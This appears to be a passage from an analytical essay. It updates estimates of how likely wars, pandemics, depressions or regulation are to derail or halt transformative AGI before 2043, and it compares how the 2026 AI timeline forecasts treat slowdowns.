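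METR's report and Naam's data provide little evidence about cheap robots, or about whether AI could do nearly every job for $25 an hour. The paper's technical estimates for software and investment look too low, but AI that speeds up research at one company is still far from meeting the paper's definition of transformative AGI. A forecaster who thinks transformative AGI is now much nearer should lower their estimate of the risk of derailment, as the hazard-rate table shows.

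### Updating the risks since 2023

The passage of time alone lowers the risk of derailment before 2043. About 16 years remained at the end of 2026. At the same yearly rates as before, the chance of a severe war in that time is about 34%, and the chance of avoiding derailment by all three kinds of disaster is about 66%. If only half of severe wars caused AGI to miss the date, the chance of avoiding derailment would be about 73%.

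Most of the war forecasts in the paper date from 2021 to 2023, and several have reached their deadlines. The six forecasters estimated the chance of a deadly conflict over Taiwan within five years, and that period ended in July 2026 without one. In late 2022, two forecasting groups gave a 5% and a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year, and Russia did not use one in that time.

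This is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too high, since something with a 14% chance usually doesn't happen. Suppose a forecaster in May 2023 had thought it equally likely that the yearly risk of a war over Taiwan was 2% or 6%, an average of 4%. After three and a half years without a war, the probability that the 2% figure was right would have risen from 50% to about 54%, and the average would have fallen only to about 3.9%. A forecaster would learn more from changes in Chinese military preparations or American policy than from the absence of a war.

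AI spending doubled in 2026 despite the Gulf war, which suggests that adding together the chances of every major war would exaggerate the risk to AI. This is a reason to estimate wars that stop chip production separately from wars in general. The Gulf war does little to change the 40%, because the estimate of severe war already depended mostly on Taiwan.

Three years is far too short to test a 1% yearly risk of a severe natural pandemic or a 0.5% yearly risk of a depression. The risk of an engineered pandemic is harder to extrapolate from the past because it may rise. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AI and cheaper biotechnology to increase it by making dangerous pathogens easier to design, though they expect the risk of a natural pandemic to fall.

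The risk of a disaster may also depend on what AI companies do next. According to Mother Jones, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that "kills very large numbers of people" or overthrows the government. He was speaking for himself, and the article calls predictions of a disaster so soon an outlier even among people who worry about AI. But if the risk of an AI disaster rises as AI becomes more capable, a constant hazard rate based on the past would understate it.

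The 30% risk of derailment by regulation is the hardest to update. The paper predicted that people would demand regulation as AI became more capable, and in 2026 they did. Members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Christiano called for a pause until AI companies had better security and more reliable ways to control their systems, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. But neither the American nor the Chinese government had stopped AI development. Public demand is therefore a poor guide to how likely restrictions are, at least while the American president opposes them.

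Regulation would also have to cover more countries to cause a halt than to cause a missed date. Rules in the United States alone might delay the first transformative AI past a given date, because the leading companies are American. A halt would require every country that could continue the work to stop.

### What do the AI forecasts of 2026 assume?

A forecast of when AI will reach a milestone can either include the chance that events such as wars or bans disrupt development, or describe what would happen without any disruption. Unless readers know which kind of forecast it is, they can't tell how likely its author thinks a halt is.

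The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shows how easy it is to mix them up. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

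At that time the group hadn't settled whether its forecasts allowed for a slowdown. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that their earlier supplementary material implied an adjustment for slowdowns with nontechnical causes. They had not thought much about it, and some of them had assumed there was no such adjustment. Since August they have forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, which they think is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

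In November, the group responded to METR's report by forecasting much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

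The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown," which clearly excludes a ban or a pause by the companies. A war that destroyed chip factories would not be a deliberate slowdown, but August's condition, as fast as technically feasible, seems to exclude such a war too. Over a single year the difference is small, because the hazard-rate calculation gives only about a 2.5% chance of a severe war.

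Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly below 50%. He gives this figure without conditions, which suggests it includes derailment. But he also says a pause by companies or governments would make "these timelines" longer, which suggests at least some of his forecasts assume no pause. Readers cannot tell how much of the remaining probability comes from slow progress and how much from a deliberate stop.

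| Forecast in 2026 | What it predicts | What it assumes about derailment |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 | Unclear when published |
| Lifland and colleagues, August | Halstead gives an automated coder a 60% chance by January 2030 | Development goes as fast as technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | A superhuman AI researcher probably arrives in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
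| Mowshowitz, November | A superhuman AI researcher has a chance below 50% in 2027 | Seems to include derailment, but gives no share |

Halstead's figure shows that a forecaster can give an AI milestone a low probability without expecting a halt. The group's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Halstead lowered this to 60% because the model seemed overconfident and might be leaving out technical obstacles, not because of war or regulation.

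Forecasting websites have a similar problem. When Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be announced, forecasters should allow for wars, bans and anything else that could delay the announcement. But the site publishes a date, and a late date may mean that forecasters expect slow technical progress, see a high chance of derailment, or both.

To separate the risk of a halt from the expected pace of progress, forecasters could be asked how likely a milestone is if nothing derails development, and how likely derailment is. Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance within five years without derailment, and gives derailment a 12% chance. The overall chance is then 53% (0.60 × 0.88). Another forecaster who answers 75% and 30% would reach almost the same overall figure (0.75 × 0.70), despite thinking derailment is more than twice as likely.

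### Why missing a date is not a halt

A derailment, an event that pushes a milestone past a stated date, can be much less serious than a halt. If transformative AGI were due in November 2042, a war that delayed it by three months would count as a derailment in the 2023 estimate. Development might continue more slowly throughout the war.

A halt can also happen without a derailment. If transformative AGI were on course for 2036, a five-year halt from 2028 to 2033 would delay it to about 2041, which is still before the deadline. The 40% risk of derailment by disaster is therefore not strictly an upper limit on the chance of a halt. But most severe wars probably wouldn't stop AI development for years, so the chance of a halt from the same disasters is likely to be much lower than 40%.

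The figures for 2100 support this. At 2.5% a year, the chance of at least one severe war between 2023 and 2100 would be about 86%, yet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give war only a 10% chance of delaying transformative AGI past 2100. If both figures are right, war would cause such a delay in only about one in nine futures with a severe war. This comparison is more relevant to very long or permanent halts than to halts of five or ten years, which could end well before 2100.

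To estimate the chance of a halt directly, a forecaster would estimate the chance that development stops everywhere for years, rather than the chance of missing a date. The hazard-rate calculation gives a 23% chance of severe war over the next ten years. The chance of a halt caused by war would be about 6% if one in four such wars stopped development for years, and about 2% if one in ten did.

That fraction matters as much as the chance of war, and it is harder to estimate. Forecasters can learn something about the chance of war from military preparations, past conflicts and their own record of predictions. No war has ever cut off most of the world's advanced chips, so forecasters have to estimate the fraction from how long the existing chips would last, how fast other countries could build factories, and whether governments would let AI companies use the chips that remained.
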